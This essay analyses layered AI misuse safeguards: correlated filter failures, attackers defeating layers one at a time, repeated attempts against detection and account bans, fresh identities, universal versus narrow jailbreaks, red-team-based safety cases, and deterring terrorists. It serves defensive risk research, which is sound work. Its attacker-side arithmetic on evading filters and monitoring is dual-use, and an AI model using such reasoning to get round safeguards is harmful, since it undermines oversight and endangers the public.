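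Different designs don't guarantee independent failures either. Experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task found that the programs' failures were quite strongly correlated. Combining the programs still made the system much more reliable on average than any one of them. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring the dependence between defences. For two filters A and B, they write

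$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Here $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the filters' average miss rates, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their miss rates for each attack. The covariance is positive if attacks that are harder for one filter to catch also tend to be harder for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other.

A hypothetical filter misses 18% of type X attacks and 2% of type Y attacks. Attacks are split evenly between the two types, so the filter misses 10% overall. The developer is choosing a second filter, and within each type the two filters fail independently.

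| Second filter | Misses X | Misses Y | Average miss rate | Both filters miss, mixed attacks | Both miss, attacker picks the better type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the first | 18% | 2% | 10% | 1.64% | 3.24% |
| Better overall, similar strengths | 12% | 2% | 7% | 1.10% | 2.16% |
| Opposite strengths | 2% | 18% | 10% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

The filter with opposite strengths is the best one to add, even though the 7% filter is better on its own. The advantage of combining opposite strengths grows when the attacker chooses what to send, because he gains nothing by switching types against that pair.

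Littlewood and Strigini call diversity "tailored" when the designer makes each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. This requires measuring each layer separately against each type of attack, but they complain that most published tests of intrusion detectors reported only averages.

AI classifiers and the model they protect may well be misled by the same requests if one company builds them all from similar models and trains them on similar examples. Identity checks fail for other reasons. Someone may pass them with borrowed documents, but he still has to disguise his question, and skill at one doesn't help with the other. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends covering several parts of a system in several ways rather than only strengthening the first line of defence.

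### Attacking the layers one at a time

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that layered AI defences were much weaker when an attacker could overcome the layers one after another. They used their own research system rather than a commercial product.

A little arithmetic explains why. Take the three independent layers that each miss 10%. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, he has to get past all three at once by luck. His chance per attempt is one in 1,000, so on average he will fail 999 times before he succeeds. Suppose instead that he learns which layer stopped him and can keep using whatever worked against the earlier ones. He now has three small problems to solve in turn. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the average number of failures as

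$$\frac{n(1-p)}{p},$$

which for three layers comes to 27. A fourth layer would raise the average from 999 to 9,999 for the attacker who learns nothing, but only from 27 to 36 for the one who learns.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers not to reveal which component blocked a request. Every refusal should have the same form and take the same time, since differences could reveal which layer was responsible. They also recommend keeping the models that serve as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones. Otherwise an attacker might be able to study a close copy of a filter without the developer knowing.

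Hiding which layer refused a request forces the attacker to get past all the layers at once, so the layers' miss rates multiply again, even though no single filter has improved. The drawback is that an honest user who gets an unexplained refusal can't easily tell what to change.

### When another layer is the wrong purchase

Every layer costs money, slows the system and blocks some legitimate requests. A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between one strong layer and several weak ones.

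A single layer that misses 1% of attacks is as good as two independent layers that each miss 10%. If the two layers are dependent, with $f = 2$, they let through 2% of attacks, twice as many as the single layer. Lohn's 2019 model shows more generally that as defences become more alike, adding more of them becomes a poorer substitute for improving them.

The best choice also depends on where the attacker profits. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) models a defender who spends a fixed budget to reduce the attacker's return on his costs. If the system contains only one thing worth taking, the best plan is to put the whole budget into a single perimeter. In another example, which resembles a website in front of a sensitive database, the best plan is to split the budget equally between the outermost and innermost barriers.

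False alarms add up as well. If three filters each wrongly block 2% of honest requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 6%. The developer might then loosen all three to keep customers, and could end up with less protection than one well-made filter would give. A new filter can also directly help attackers if its refusals look different from the others', because attackers can learn something about how the system works from the difference.

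A single layer is still not generally better than several, because no existing filter is perfect and a second layer that fails differently can catch what the first one misses. But the number of layers is a weak indicator of how safe a system is.

### From one attempt to a campaign

The discussion so far has covered how many attacks get through. Premise 2 of the argument for imperfect safeguards is about the person who fails and tries again.

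Let the whole system's pass rate be 1%, slightly better than the 1.4% that Gray Swan reported for GPT-6 Astra on chemical weapons. If every attempt has the same independent chance, then 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

An attacker who can make 100 attempts is more likely than not to get through a system that blocks 99% of attempts. After 300 attempts, the attacker's chance of having got through is about 95%.

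Blocking alone therefore can't defeat a patient attacker. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a nuclear site are not independent layers, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder, and someone must still respond in time to stop him. Lohn similarly separates "blockade", in which the barriers themselves must hold, from "delay", in which they only have to hold the attacker up until the defender finds and removes him. In his simplest model of delay, the defender needs more barriers than the attacker can break in the time it takes to discover and expel him. If the defender needs ten days to do that and the attacker needs two days to break each barrier, the defender needs more than five barriers.

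With AI, the response is usually to close the account. Suppose each failed attempt ends the campaign with probability $q$, the detection rate. This is the chance of losing access, which is much milder than the chance of arrest or other punishment. On his first attempt the attacker succeeds with probability $p$. If he fails and keeps his access, he is back where he started. His chance of eventual success, $S$, is therefore

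$$S = p + (1-p)(1-q)S, \quad \text{which gives} \quad S = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}.$$

If an attacker keeps trying until he gets past the filters or is detected, and each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, then raising the detection rate from 5% to 50% per attempt cuts his chance of success from 17% to 2%. The filters still pass 1% of attempts, but the average campaign lasts two attempts instead of 17.

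Under the attacker's decision rule, the man who valued success at 100 would try only if his chance exceeded 15%, so a 1% chance on a single attempt would not tempt him. But if he expects a detection rate of 5%, his chance over the whole campaign is 17%, and he goes ahead unless the extra attempts take substantial resources.

Raising the detection rate can harm honest users, because they also trigger filters. Suppose a biologist sends 1,000 requests a year to a model whose filter wrongly blocks one honest request in 1,000. If each block carried a 50% chance of a ban, she would have a 39% chance of losing her account within the year. At a 5% chance per block, her risk would be about 5%. This is a good reason for the graduated scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, in which a suspension and a warning come before a ban.

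Lohn's 2025 paper models an attacker who beats the layers one at a time and may be detected along the way. Its main example has 15 layers. Each attempt has a 5% chance of beating a layer, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The attacker fails 285 times on average, and Lohn calculates that the chance of going undetected through that many failures is about one in 2.2 million.

That figure is too favourable to the defender, because some attackers are lucky and need far fewer than 285 attempts. Applying the formula for $S$ to each layer gives the attacker a 51% chance of getting past it before detection. His chance of getting past all 15 is then about one in 22,000, a hundred times higher than Lohn's figure. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since each added layer roughly halves the attacker's chance. But the defender needs more layers than the paper suggests, especially when there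 are many attackers.

### Fresh identities

A ban ends a campaign only if the attacker can't come back. Suppose he has ten identities and uses each until he succeeds or loses it. His chance of success rises from $S$, the chance with one identity, to $1-(1-S)^{10}$. In the table, the pass rate stays at 1%.

| Detection rate | Average attempts per identity | Success with one identity | Success with ten identities |
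|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 18% |

At a detection rate of 5%, using ten identities instead of one raises an attacker's chance of success from 17% to 84%. Replacement accounts can therefore undo most of the benefit of monitoring, unless identity checks limit how many an attacker can get.

The table assumes that each identity gives him a completely fresh start. In practice he remembers what he learned with the earlier ones, which should improve his chances. But the developer may close a new account sooner than the table assumes if it can link the account to a banned one by payment details or pattern of requests. Lohn treats a removed attacker who returns as an additional attacker, and assumes that the defender has meanwhile repaired whatever he broke. Detection helps a developer much less if it bans the account without repairing the weakness.

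### Thirty answers or one jailbreak

The calculations above count one success as victory, but many harmful projects would need help at several stages.

Suppose an attacker needs 30 separate answers. With narrow jailbreaks, he must find a new bypass for each one. If he allows himself 100 attempts per answer at a 1% pass rate, he gets any given answer with probability 0.63. His chance of getting all 30 is

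$$0.63^{30} \approx 0.000001,$$

or about one in a million. With a universal jailbreak, he needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding one, 100 attempts restore his chance to 63%.

The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the limit of 100 attempts for each answer. If he can divide the same 3,000 attempts however he likes, he can use the ones left over from easy answers on the harder ones. He then needs 30 successes in 3,000 attempts, which is the number he would get on average, and his chance is slightly better than even. Without detection, then, having to rely on narrow jailbreaks mainly slows him down, because he needs 3,000 attempts on average, compared with 100 for the universal jailbreak.

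Detection makes that extra work risky for him. At a detection rate of 5%, he loses an average of about five accounts for every success, so he would lose about five finding one universal jailbreak and about 150 finding 30 narrow ones. Even if he can replace five accounts, he may well be unable to replace 150.

A universal jailbreak is probably harder to find than a narrow one, so giving both a 1% chance overstates the attacker's odds of finding the universal one. But finding it still takes fewer attempts on average than finding 30 narrow ones, as long as it is less than 30 times as hard to find as each of them. The calculation also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one narrow bypass that helps with the next. If the 30 requests are similar, a bypass for one may work for several, and the distinction between narrow and universal becomes a matter of degree.

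### When attempts are not independent

A 1% pass rate may mean that any request has a 1% chance of getting through, in which case an attacker can improve his odds by trying repeatedly. Or it may mean that 1% of methods always work and the rest never do. An attacker who then repeats one method 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, because the repeats add nothing to the first attempt. Lohn notes that ordinary computer worms usually have this limitation, since a defence that stops one copy will typically stop them all. He expects AI to make automated attacks more varied, which would bring their chance of success closer to the 63% calculated for 100 independent attempts.

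Sharing a jailbreak breaks the assumption in a way that is worse for the defender. Until the developer fixes the weakness, someone who reads about a working universal jailbreak is almost certain to succeed on his first attempt. Because he has no string of failures, detecting failed attempts offers almost no protection against him. The developer has to notice misuse in requests that its filters have already let through.

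Lohn's 2025 model omits sharing among attackers, on the grounds that they would fear alerting the defender. This is plausible for criminals who have broken into a company's network and want to stay there. It fits jailbreaks less well, because the curious users who publish them have no harmful plan to protect.

Lohn (2019) argues that similarity between attackers can also help the defender. If 100 attackers each invent their own method, and each method has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one attacker gets through is 63%. If all 100 copy the same method, that chance falls to 1%, but when the method works, all 100 get through. The average number of successes is one in both cases.

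For a company guarding its network, the second group may be much less dangerous, since a single break-in can be as bad as many. For a developer worried about mass harm, 100 simultaneous successes are more dangerous than one, because an attacker needs more than a model's help. Each additional person who gets that help might also have the skill and materials to complete an attack.

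## How much added effort puts attackers off

An attacker who is never caught may still lose patience and give up. Clymer and colleagues base their argument for safeguards on this, and they estimate harm from the extra time that safeguards force an attacker to spend.

### The argument as a safety case

Clymer and colleagues present their argument as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For misuse, Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case. A developer can argue that its AI lacks the ability to help with serious harm, or that particular measures keep people from misusing the abilities it has. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper has to make the second argument, because its AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards.

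Its main claim is that the guarded assistant adds no more expected harm than a set threshold allows. Three narrower claims support this: the assistant can add serious harm only by helping novices along one identified route; harm along that route stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures; and the developer will do both. Each divides into smaller claims, down to individual pieces of evidence, so a critic can see which evidence is meant to support which claim.

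The developer first has to say how much harm it would accept, for example in deaths or dollars a year. Not every company has done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI, the maker of the Grok models, a score of 0% on whether its risk tolerance is stated fully in numbers. xAI's framework refers to "non-trivial risk" without giving a probability.

### Measuring the obstacle

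The main measurement comes from a red team, people hired to attack a system to test it. Experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route to misuse, and the red team tries to get the guarded assistant to fulfil them. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (help as good as the unguarded assistant would give). Each tester's results are then plotted as a curve relating time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

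The case fails if the testers are less diligent or less able than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer pay testers for success, replace those who do badly, and hire nobody who owns shares in the company. Testers may take the requests in any order, whereas a real attacker needs answers in the order his project requires. They may also buy jailbreaks that a novice could afford.

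The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept getting banned would spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to replace the account to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that testers cannot use. Suppose a tester gets 20 requests fulfilled in 100 hours and would have lost four accounts. If each account takes 25 hours to replace, his curve shows 20 requests for 200 hours.

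Measuring bans in lost hours puts all the safeguards on one scale, but it works poorly for some attackers. An attacker who cannot get a second account has lost the assistant permanently, and one who fears a police report may stop for reasons unrelated to time.

### From hours to expected harm

The next step converts time into harm. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

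Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. The function $f_T(t)$ describes how novices differ in the time they are willing to invest, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who invests time $t$. For each length of time, the formula multiplies the share of novices who would invest that much by their chance of success. It then adds up the results and multiplies the total by the number of attempts and the average damage.

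The developer needs three versions of $p(t)$. Experts estimate $p_{\text{none}}$, for a world without the assistant, and $p_{\text{pre}}$, for an assistant without safeguards. The third, $p_{\text{post}}$, is for the guarded assistant. The uplift is then

$$R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{post}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right] f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The paper's printed formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ has $p_{\text{pre}}$ under the integral, apparently by mistake, since the paper defines $R_{\text{none}}$ as the risk with no assistant deployed. If the formula were taken literally, the subtraction would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one. Safeguards can only slow a novice down in this model, so the result would never be above zero and every assistant would pass.

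Nobody can measure $p_{\text{post}}$ directly. Clymer and colleagues get it by moving the unguarded curve to the right:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

$Q$ is the number of requests a novice makes per week without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the time the red team needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. Suppose a project takes 150 requests and $Q$ is 15, so the novice needs 10 weeks without safeguards. If $E(150)$ is 30 weeks, he now needs 40. His chance of success after 40 weeks is the same as it would have been after 10 weeks without safeguards, so the safeguards deter only to the extent that people give up before finishing.

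### Ten weeks or forty

How many novices give up depends on $f_T$, the distribution of the time they are willing to invest. Suppose first that it is exponential with a mean of 10 weeks. The share willing to invest at least $t$ weeks is then $e^{-t/10}$, so raising the time needed from 10 weeks to 40 cuts the number still willing by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

Suppose instead that willingness follows a power law with exponent 1, so the share still willing is proportional to $1/t$. Quadrupling the work then leaves a quarter as many people willing. The same safeguards, measured by the same red team, reduce the number of attackers twentyfold in the previous case and fourfold in this one.

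The table sets the two distributions equal at 10 weeks.

| Weeks needed | Still willing, exponential | Still willing, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| 40 | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| 80 | 0.03% | 4.6% |

Even if a researcher could follow 100 such people for 20 weeks, they would expect about 14 left in one case and 18 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. By 80 weeks, more than 100 times as many would be left under the power law as in the other case. To get a twentyfold reduction under the power law, safeguards would have to stretch the project to about 200 weeks, or nearly four years.

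The effect on the final estimate is smaller than this but can still change the decision on whether to release. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, one in ten people who finish the project succeeds, each success does a billion dollars of damage, and the project would take 60 weeks without AI.

| Expected harm per year, in millions of dollars | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant (60 weeks) | 2.5 | 61 |
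| Assistant without safeguards (10 weeks) | 368 | 368 |
| Assistant with safeguards (40 weeks) | 18 | 92 |
| Uplift with safeguards | 16 | 31 |

With a threshold of 20 million dollars, the developer may release the assistant if willingness is exponential but not if it follows the power law. The uplifts differ only about twofold because patient people are dangerous without AI too, and uplift excludes the harm they would have done anyway.

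There is little evidence about how long real attackers would persist. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses the closest thing to a measurement, a survey in which biosecurity experts and forecasters estimated how many would-be attackers would persevere for a given number of months, and how likely they would then be to succeed at the laboratory part of an attack. For people with a science degree but no specialist training, the median answers imply that 63% of successes would come from the minority who invest at least a year, and 85% from those who invest at least six months. These estimates are judgements about people whom nobody has observed trying.

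Righetti also cites a study of terrorists who acted alone, in which an average of 1,900 days passed between the first preparatory act and arrest. For four in five, the gap was more than a year. If the time people persisted followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks, only about one in 180 would still be trying after a year. The comparison overstates the terrorists' persistence, as Righetti acknowledges, because someone can remain free for years while doing very little towards an attack. It still gives a developer some reason to distrust a distribution in which so few people persist for long.

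Variation in evasion time also affects how many attackers finish. Suppose that evading the safeguards takes 30 weeks on average, but one novice in ten finds a working jailbreak at once while the others need just over 33 weeks. If willingness is exponentially distributed, 4.9% of those who start will finish the project, compared with 1.8% if everyone needs exactly 30 weeks. Three quarters of those who finish are novices who found a jailbreak at once. Clymer and colleagues treat $E(r)$ as varying from person to person, and a developer who put the red team's average into the formula instead would underestimate the harm.

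### If the safeguards suddenly fail

A test before release provides little information about a jailbreak that someone discovers six months later. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching after release, and the developer commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within one month of noticing the problem. The developer can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

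One simulation tests whether a month is soon enough if the safeguards collapse. Novices start their projects on random days. Risk rises after the assistant's release, then levels off until a universal jailbreak defeats every safeguard at once. Risk then climbs quickly towards a new, higher level and crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears.

According to the paper, one month is short enough. But the month starts when the developer notices the jailbreak, while the three months start when the jailbreak appears, so the developer has about two months to notice it. The developer will probably notice a published jailbreak in that time, but may miss one that an attacker keeps private.

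Both figures are illustrative. The paper calls the one-month limit arbitrary, and the three months come from example parameters. In the worked example above, there would be no delay. If the effort of evasion is spread evenly over the project, people already partway through can suddenly work four times as fast, so four times as many finish each week. Expected harm immediately jumps from 18 to 73 million dollars a year, far above the threshold. A developer that releases a model with risk just below its limit therefore has very little time to respond to such a change.

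The simulation may also have exaggerated the rise in risk, because the published outline of the program appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. If the simulation did the same, the true delay with those parameters would be longer than three months.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift calculation. They say some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so any error overstates the risk.

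They assume that no novice causes large-scale harm with less than two weeks' work. This is reasonable for a long project with many stages, but it fails for the threats they leave open, where a handful of answers would be enough. They add that it is hard to write a representative set of requests for a field with many routes to harm, such as malicious software. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If the red team cannot get help with those, other attackers probably cannot get help with the rest.

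The model treats the number of attempts per year as fixed and spread evenly over time, but in Righetti's estimates for a scenario with highly capable AI, the share of people who try in a given year doubles in every group except trained laboratory biologists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) likewise predicts that a better chance of success may attract more attackers. In the worked example, doubling the attempts on the guarded assistant raises the uplift under exponential willingness from 16 to 34 million dollars, so the developer that passed now fails. Assuming a fixed number of attempts can also understate the benefit of safeguards, because those with a strong reputation may keep people from starting.

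Attempts are also assumed to be independent of one another. This affects expected harm less than it might seem, because the average number of successes is the same whether they come singly or in clusters, as long as each attempt has the right probability. But a shared jailbreak changes that probability for everyone at once, so it required a separate simulation. Clustered attacks could also do more damage than the same number of isolated ones, since emergency services would have to handle several at once.

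Within a single attempt, the formula also gives a man who works for 40 weeks with safeguards in place the same chance of success as a man who works for 10 weeks without them. If patient people tend to be more capable, the formula understates the first man's chance. Righetti suggests such a link when he remarks that trained biologists may keep trying for longer because they expect to succeed.

In the equations, the assistant affects risk only through time. It changes $p(t)$, while the damage per success, the number of attempts and people's willingness to persist stay the same. In practice, an AI could also help an attacker choose a more damaging plan, and its encouragement or a run of good answers might persuade him to continue for longer than he had intended. A developer could allow for this by giving the guarded assistant its own values of $a$, $D$ and $f_T$, but this would add three more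 quantities that nobody has measured.

Novices are assumed to make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, but a real attacker would adapt. If half of the example's 30 weeks of evasion is spent getting a few heavily guarded answers, and he can find those in other ways in five weeks, the project takes 30 weeks instead of 40. Under exponential willingness, the share who finish then rises from 1.8% to 5%.

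The same assumption can make safeguards look more effective than they are. If the project took only 30 weeks without AI, a novice who insisted on using the guarded assistant would need ten weeks more than one who ignored it. The formula would then give a negative uplift, implying that releasing the assistant prevents attacks by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers may waste time this way, but a cautious developer should count a negative result as zero.

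Finally, a novice aims for a fixed number of requests per day and gains nothing from more. In the example case, experts judge that he could use at most three answers a day, because he has to act on each one before he needs the next. With the developer's daily repairs, even a universal jailbreak would give him only about three answers before it stopped working. If he could use all 150 answers at once, he might collect them in an afternoon, before the daily repair. The limit is plausible for manual work but much less plausible for a cyberattack, in which software can use the answers as fast as the assistant produces them.

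Whether these assumptions are conservative is a matter of judgement. The safety case relies on "expert assessment" as evidence that the six assumptions and the parameters err on the safe side, and that the requests represent what attackers would ask. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution wherever a decision depends on its details. They also warn against making every estimate pessimistic, because repeated false alarms would burden the developer needlessly.

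### Other ways to estimate the risk

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), several of whose staff worked on the safety case, presents it as one path among others. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also mentions societal resilience. In the uplift formula, resilience measures would lower the damage $D$ or the chance of success without changing the time needed for evasion.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for modeling risk, but that there is no agreement on what those are. They compare two leading proposals. One describes a path from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which success at a late stage of an attack can depend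 on success at earlier ones, rather than being assumed independent of it. A developer can update the network as test results arrive, but it needs many more estimates, and experts find it hard to give reliable ones.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) drops the fixed number of attempts. It expresses the extra attempts that AI makes possible as a fraction of existing attempts and gives them their own success rate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) leaves out the time curve as well. It assumes that safeguards on an open-weight model deter some share of opportunistic misuse, while sophisticated users remove them. The safeguards are then worth having if the harm they deter outweighs the hindrance to people who use the model for defence. This is simpler, but the share deterred is as hard to observe as the distribution of willingness it replaces.

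Some researchers stop short of estimating harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets criteria for how much a model may improve non-experts' attack plans, and compares groups who write or revise plans with and without the model's help. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures how safeguards change the answers that biology users receive, but states that its measures do not establish the probability of misuse or any reduction in biological risk. Clymer and colleagues try to link safeguards to misuse and risk, but they have to rely on quantities such as $f_T$.

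*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. A memo of the same name reports that experts expected the risk to fall back close to its starting level if models were closed and guarded and companies that make synthetic DNA screened customers and orders. This forecast supports layered protection, but it covers the two measures together, so it does not show how much the AI safeguards would achieve alone.

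Forecasters also doubt that risk rises in proportion to measured gains in laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future trial found that AI improved people's laboratory skills fivefold.

### Novices only

The claim that the assistant adds serious harm only by helping novices implies that it adds no serious harm by helping anyone more experienced. The evidence for this claim is again expert assessment.

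Righetti estimates that people with a science degree outnumber biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training by more than 100 to one, but that the number who could complete the laboratory work is only several times the number of biologists who could. He concludes that a significant part of today's risk still comes from experts. In his scenario with highly capable AI, the experts' success rate in the laboratory doubles from 20% to 40%, an increase that a calculation limited to novices leaves out.

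## Determined adversaries and whether they can be deterred

Clymer and colleagues built their safety case around novices, many of whom give up as the work takes longer. Critics of layered safeguards usually have someone more determined in mind. "Determined" covers several traits, and a person can have one without the others.

### Four traits

A persistent attacker keeps trying for months or years, and what he can achieve in that time depends on his skill and resources. People who worry about determined attackers tend to picture someone with plenty of both. Some attackers will also accept death or prison. Those who insist on a particular weapon may give up if they can't get it, but those who want mass death by any means will look for another route.

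Each trait affects a different part of the attacker's decision rule. Persistence makes trying seem less burdensome, skill raises the chance of success, indifference to survival makes the penalty matter less, and attachment makes the alternatives less appealing. The table gives rough generalisations about five kinds of adversary.

| Adversary | Persistence | Skill and resources | Indifference to survival | Attachment |
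|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novice | Hours or days | Low | None | Weak, since any forbidden answer will do |
| Profit-seeking criminal | As long as it pays | Varies widely | Low | Weak, since money is the aim |
| Lone attacker | Often months or years | Usually low | Sometimes high | Varies |
| Organised terrorist group | Years | Moderate, and it can recruit | High in some members, low in others | Strong to the cause, often weaker to the method |
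| State programme | Decades | High | Low | Varies with policy |

Refusal training and filters will stop most curious novices, who soon lose interest. They do the most harm when they publish a jailbreak that someone else uses. Criminals have an income and their freedom to lose, so identity checks and the threat of prosecution affect them too.

Lone attackers may not fear prison, but they are usually short of skill, money and spare identities, so account bans can hinder them even without deterring them. An organised group can spread its requests over many members' accounts so that none looks suspicious. The developer then has to link the accounts or get help from the police.

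Safeguards on a public model do little against a state, which can train its own model or try to steal one. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Against such a state, a developer's most useful measure is to protect the model's parameters from theft, and other measures are up to governments.

### Why weak defences stop most criminals

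In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argue that most internet users escape harm each year, even though their defences have many gaps, because a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let a criminal into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs more than the accounts it would unlock are worth.

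Suppose each name costs $1 to discover, one name in 1,000 opens an account, and an account yields $500. An attack on a million users then costs $1 million and brings in $500,000, so a sensible criminal doesn't attempt it. The 1,000 people with bad passwords escape because he can't tell in advance who they are.

This protection disappears for anyone an attacker has singled out. An attacker who values one particular account at $10,000 will spend a dollar to find out the dog's name, because he doesn't need the method to be profitable across a million users.

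Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon wants one success and may not care about money. A developer whose safeguards have driven away fraudsters therefore has little reason to conclude that they would also discourage someone seeking a weapon.

The profit-seeker may not stay deterred either. If AI cut the cost of finding each name to ten cents, the same attack would cost $100,000 and still bring in $500,000.

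### The case that terrorists cannot be deterred

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars decided that deterrence was of little use against terrorists. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". The political scientist Richard Betts wrote that deterrence had "limited efficacy" in modern counterterrorism. Trager and Zagorcheva quote and dispute both views in the journal *International Security*, where they divide the sceptics' case into three claims.

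One argument that terrorists cannot be deterred is that they are irrational and do not weigh costs against benefits. Another is that they are willing to die for their goals, so no punishment can frighten them. The last is that they have no "return address", so a state cannot find them to retaliate.

Extreme motivation is the most serious of these problems, because an attacker who values success enough is harder to deter by either denial or punishment. Irrationality and anonymity matter less against filters, which can stop attackers who have either trait.

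The September 11 attacks are ambiguous evidence about whether al-Qaeda could be deterred. In the RAND study *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Davis and Jenkins (2002) call them a profound failure of deterrence but put much of the blame on earlier American weakness. The United States withdrew its forces after the attacks in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, and made no visible military response to the bombing of the warship USS Cole in 2000. Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, described American soldiers as cowardly. On this account, he had concluded that the United States would back down, so the attacks don't show that he was indifferent to its response.

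Davis and Jenkins acknowledge another reading, in which al-Qaeda knew retaliation was certain and thought it might help its cause. Nobody can observe how bin Laden would have responded to a more credible threat, so the matter can't be settled that way.

### Threatening the cause

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that deterrence requires only that a group's decisions depend to some extent on what it stands to gain or lose. They point out that terrorist groups choose tactics to advance their goals and sometimes cooperate with people whose beliefs they oppose. They define motivation as how far terrorists value their political goals above goods such as life, liberty and property. By that definition, the most motivated terrorists have the most to lose if a state can put those political goals at risk.

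Such a threat works only if the state can leave the group better off for complying, which requires an outcome that both sides prefer to an all-out fight. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that highly motivated groups whose aims are exactly opposed to the state's cannot be deterred. When the state is the United States, they place only parts of the al-Qaeda network in that category, because most terrorist groups care mainly about a local conflict.

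Their main evidence comes from the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a group fighting for Muslim autonomy in the southern Philippines. It kept fighting after the army overran its main base in 2000, which suggests it was strongly motivated. After September 2001 the American and Philippine governments pressed it to break with al-Qaeda and an allied Southeast Asian group, Jemaah Islamiah. They threatened to add the MILF to the American list of terrorist organisations, while the Philippine government continued to negotiate over autonomy. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks, and it later gave the army intelligence.

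Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this with the use of force against another Philippine group, Abu Sayyaf. In a 2002 operation, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the group moved to another island.

The MILF is a better test than most, because it had cooperated with al-Qaeda before and so had presumably wanted to. But the American ambassador's explicit warnings date from 2003, after the MILF had made its promise, so the case relies partly on earlier threats that Trager and Zagorcheva infer. The comparison with Abu Sayyaf is also imperfect, since that group was much smaller and apparently interested mainly in ransom.

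A second example is a 1996 agreement in which the Lebanese group Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Writing in the winter of 2005–06, Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict up to then, but Hezbollah and Israel went to war in July 2006. The ten years of restraint still had some value, but they depended on conditions that did not last.

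An AI developer can't copy this approach because it has no political concessions to offer or withdraw and doesn't know what most of its anonymous users want. Governments might use such threats against known groups, but the safeguards would then contribute little to the deterrence.

### Deterring people early

Another of Trager and Zagorcheva's proposals fits AI better. A large attack takes many steps, and they recommend threatening people during the early steps, when success is still doubtful. Some people who would die for an attack that was sure to succeed may be unwilling to start one that might fail.

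Suppose an attacker values success at 100 and has a 10% chance of getting caught at each stage. At the start, when his chance of success is only 5%, his expected gain is 5, so a penalty above 50 is enough to deter him. On the eve of the attack, if his chance of success is 80%, his expected gain is 80, so the penalty would have to exceed 800.

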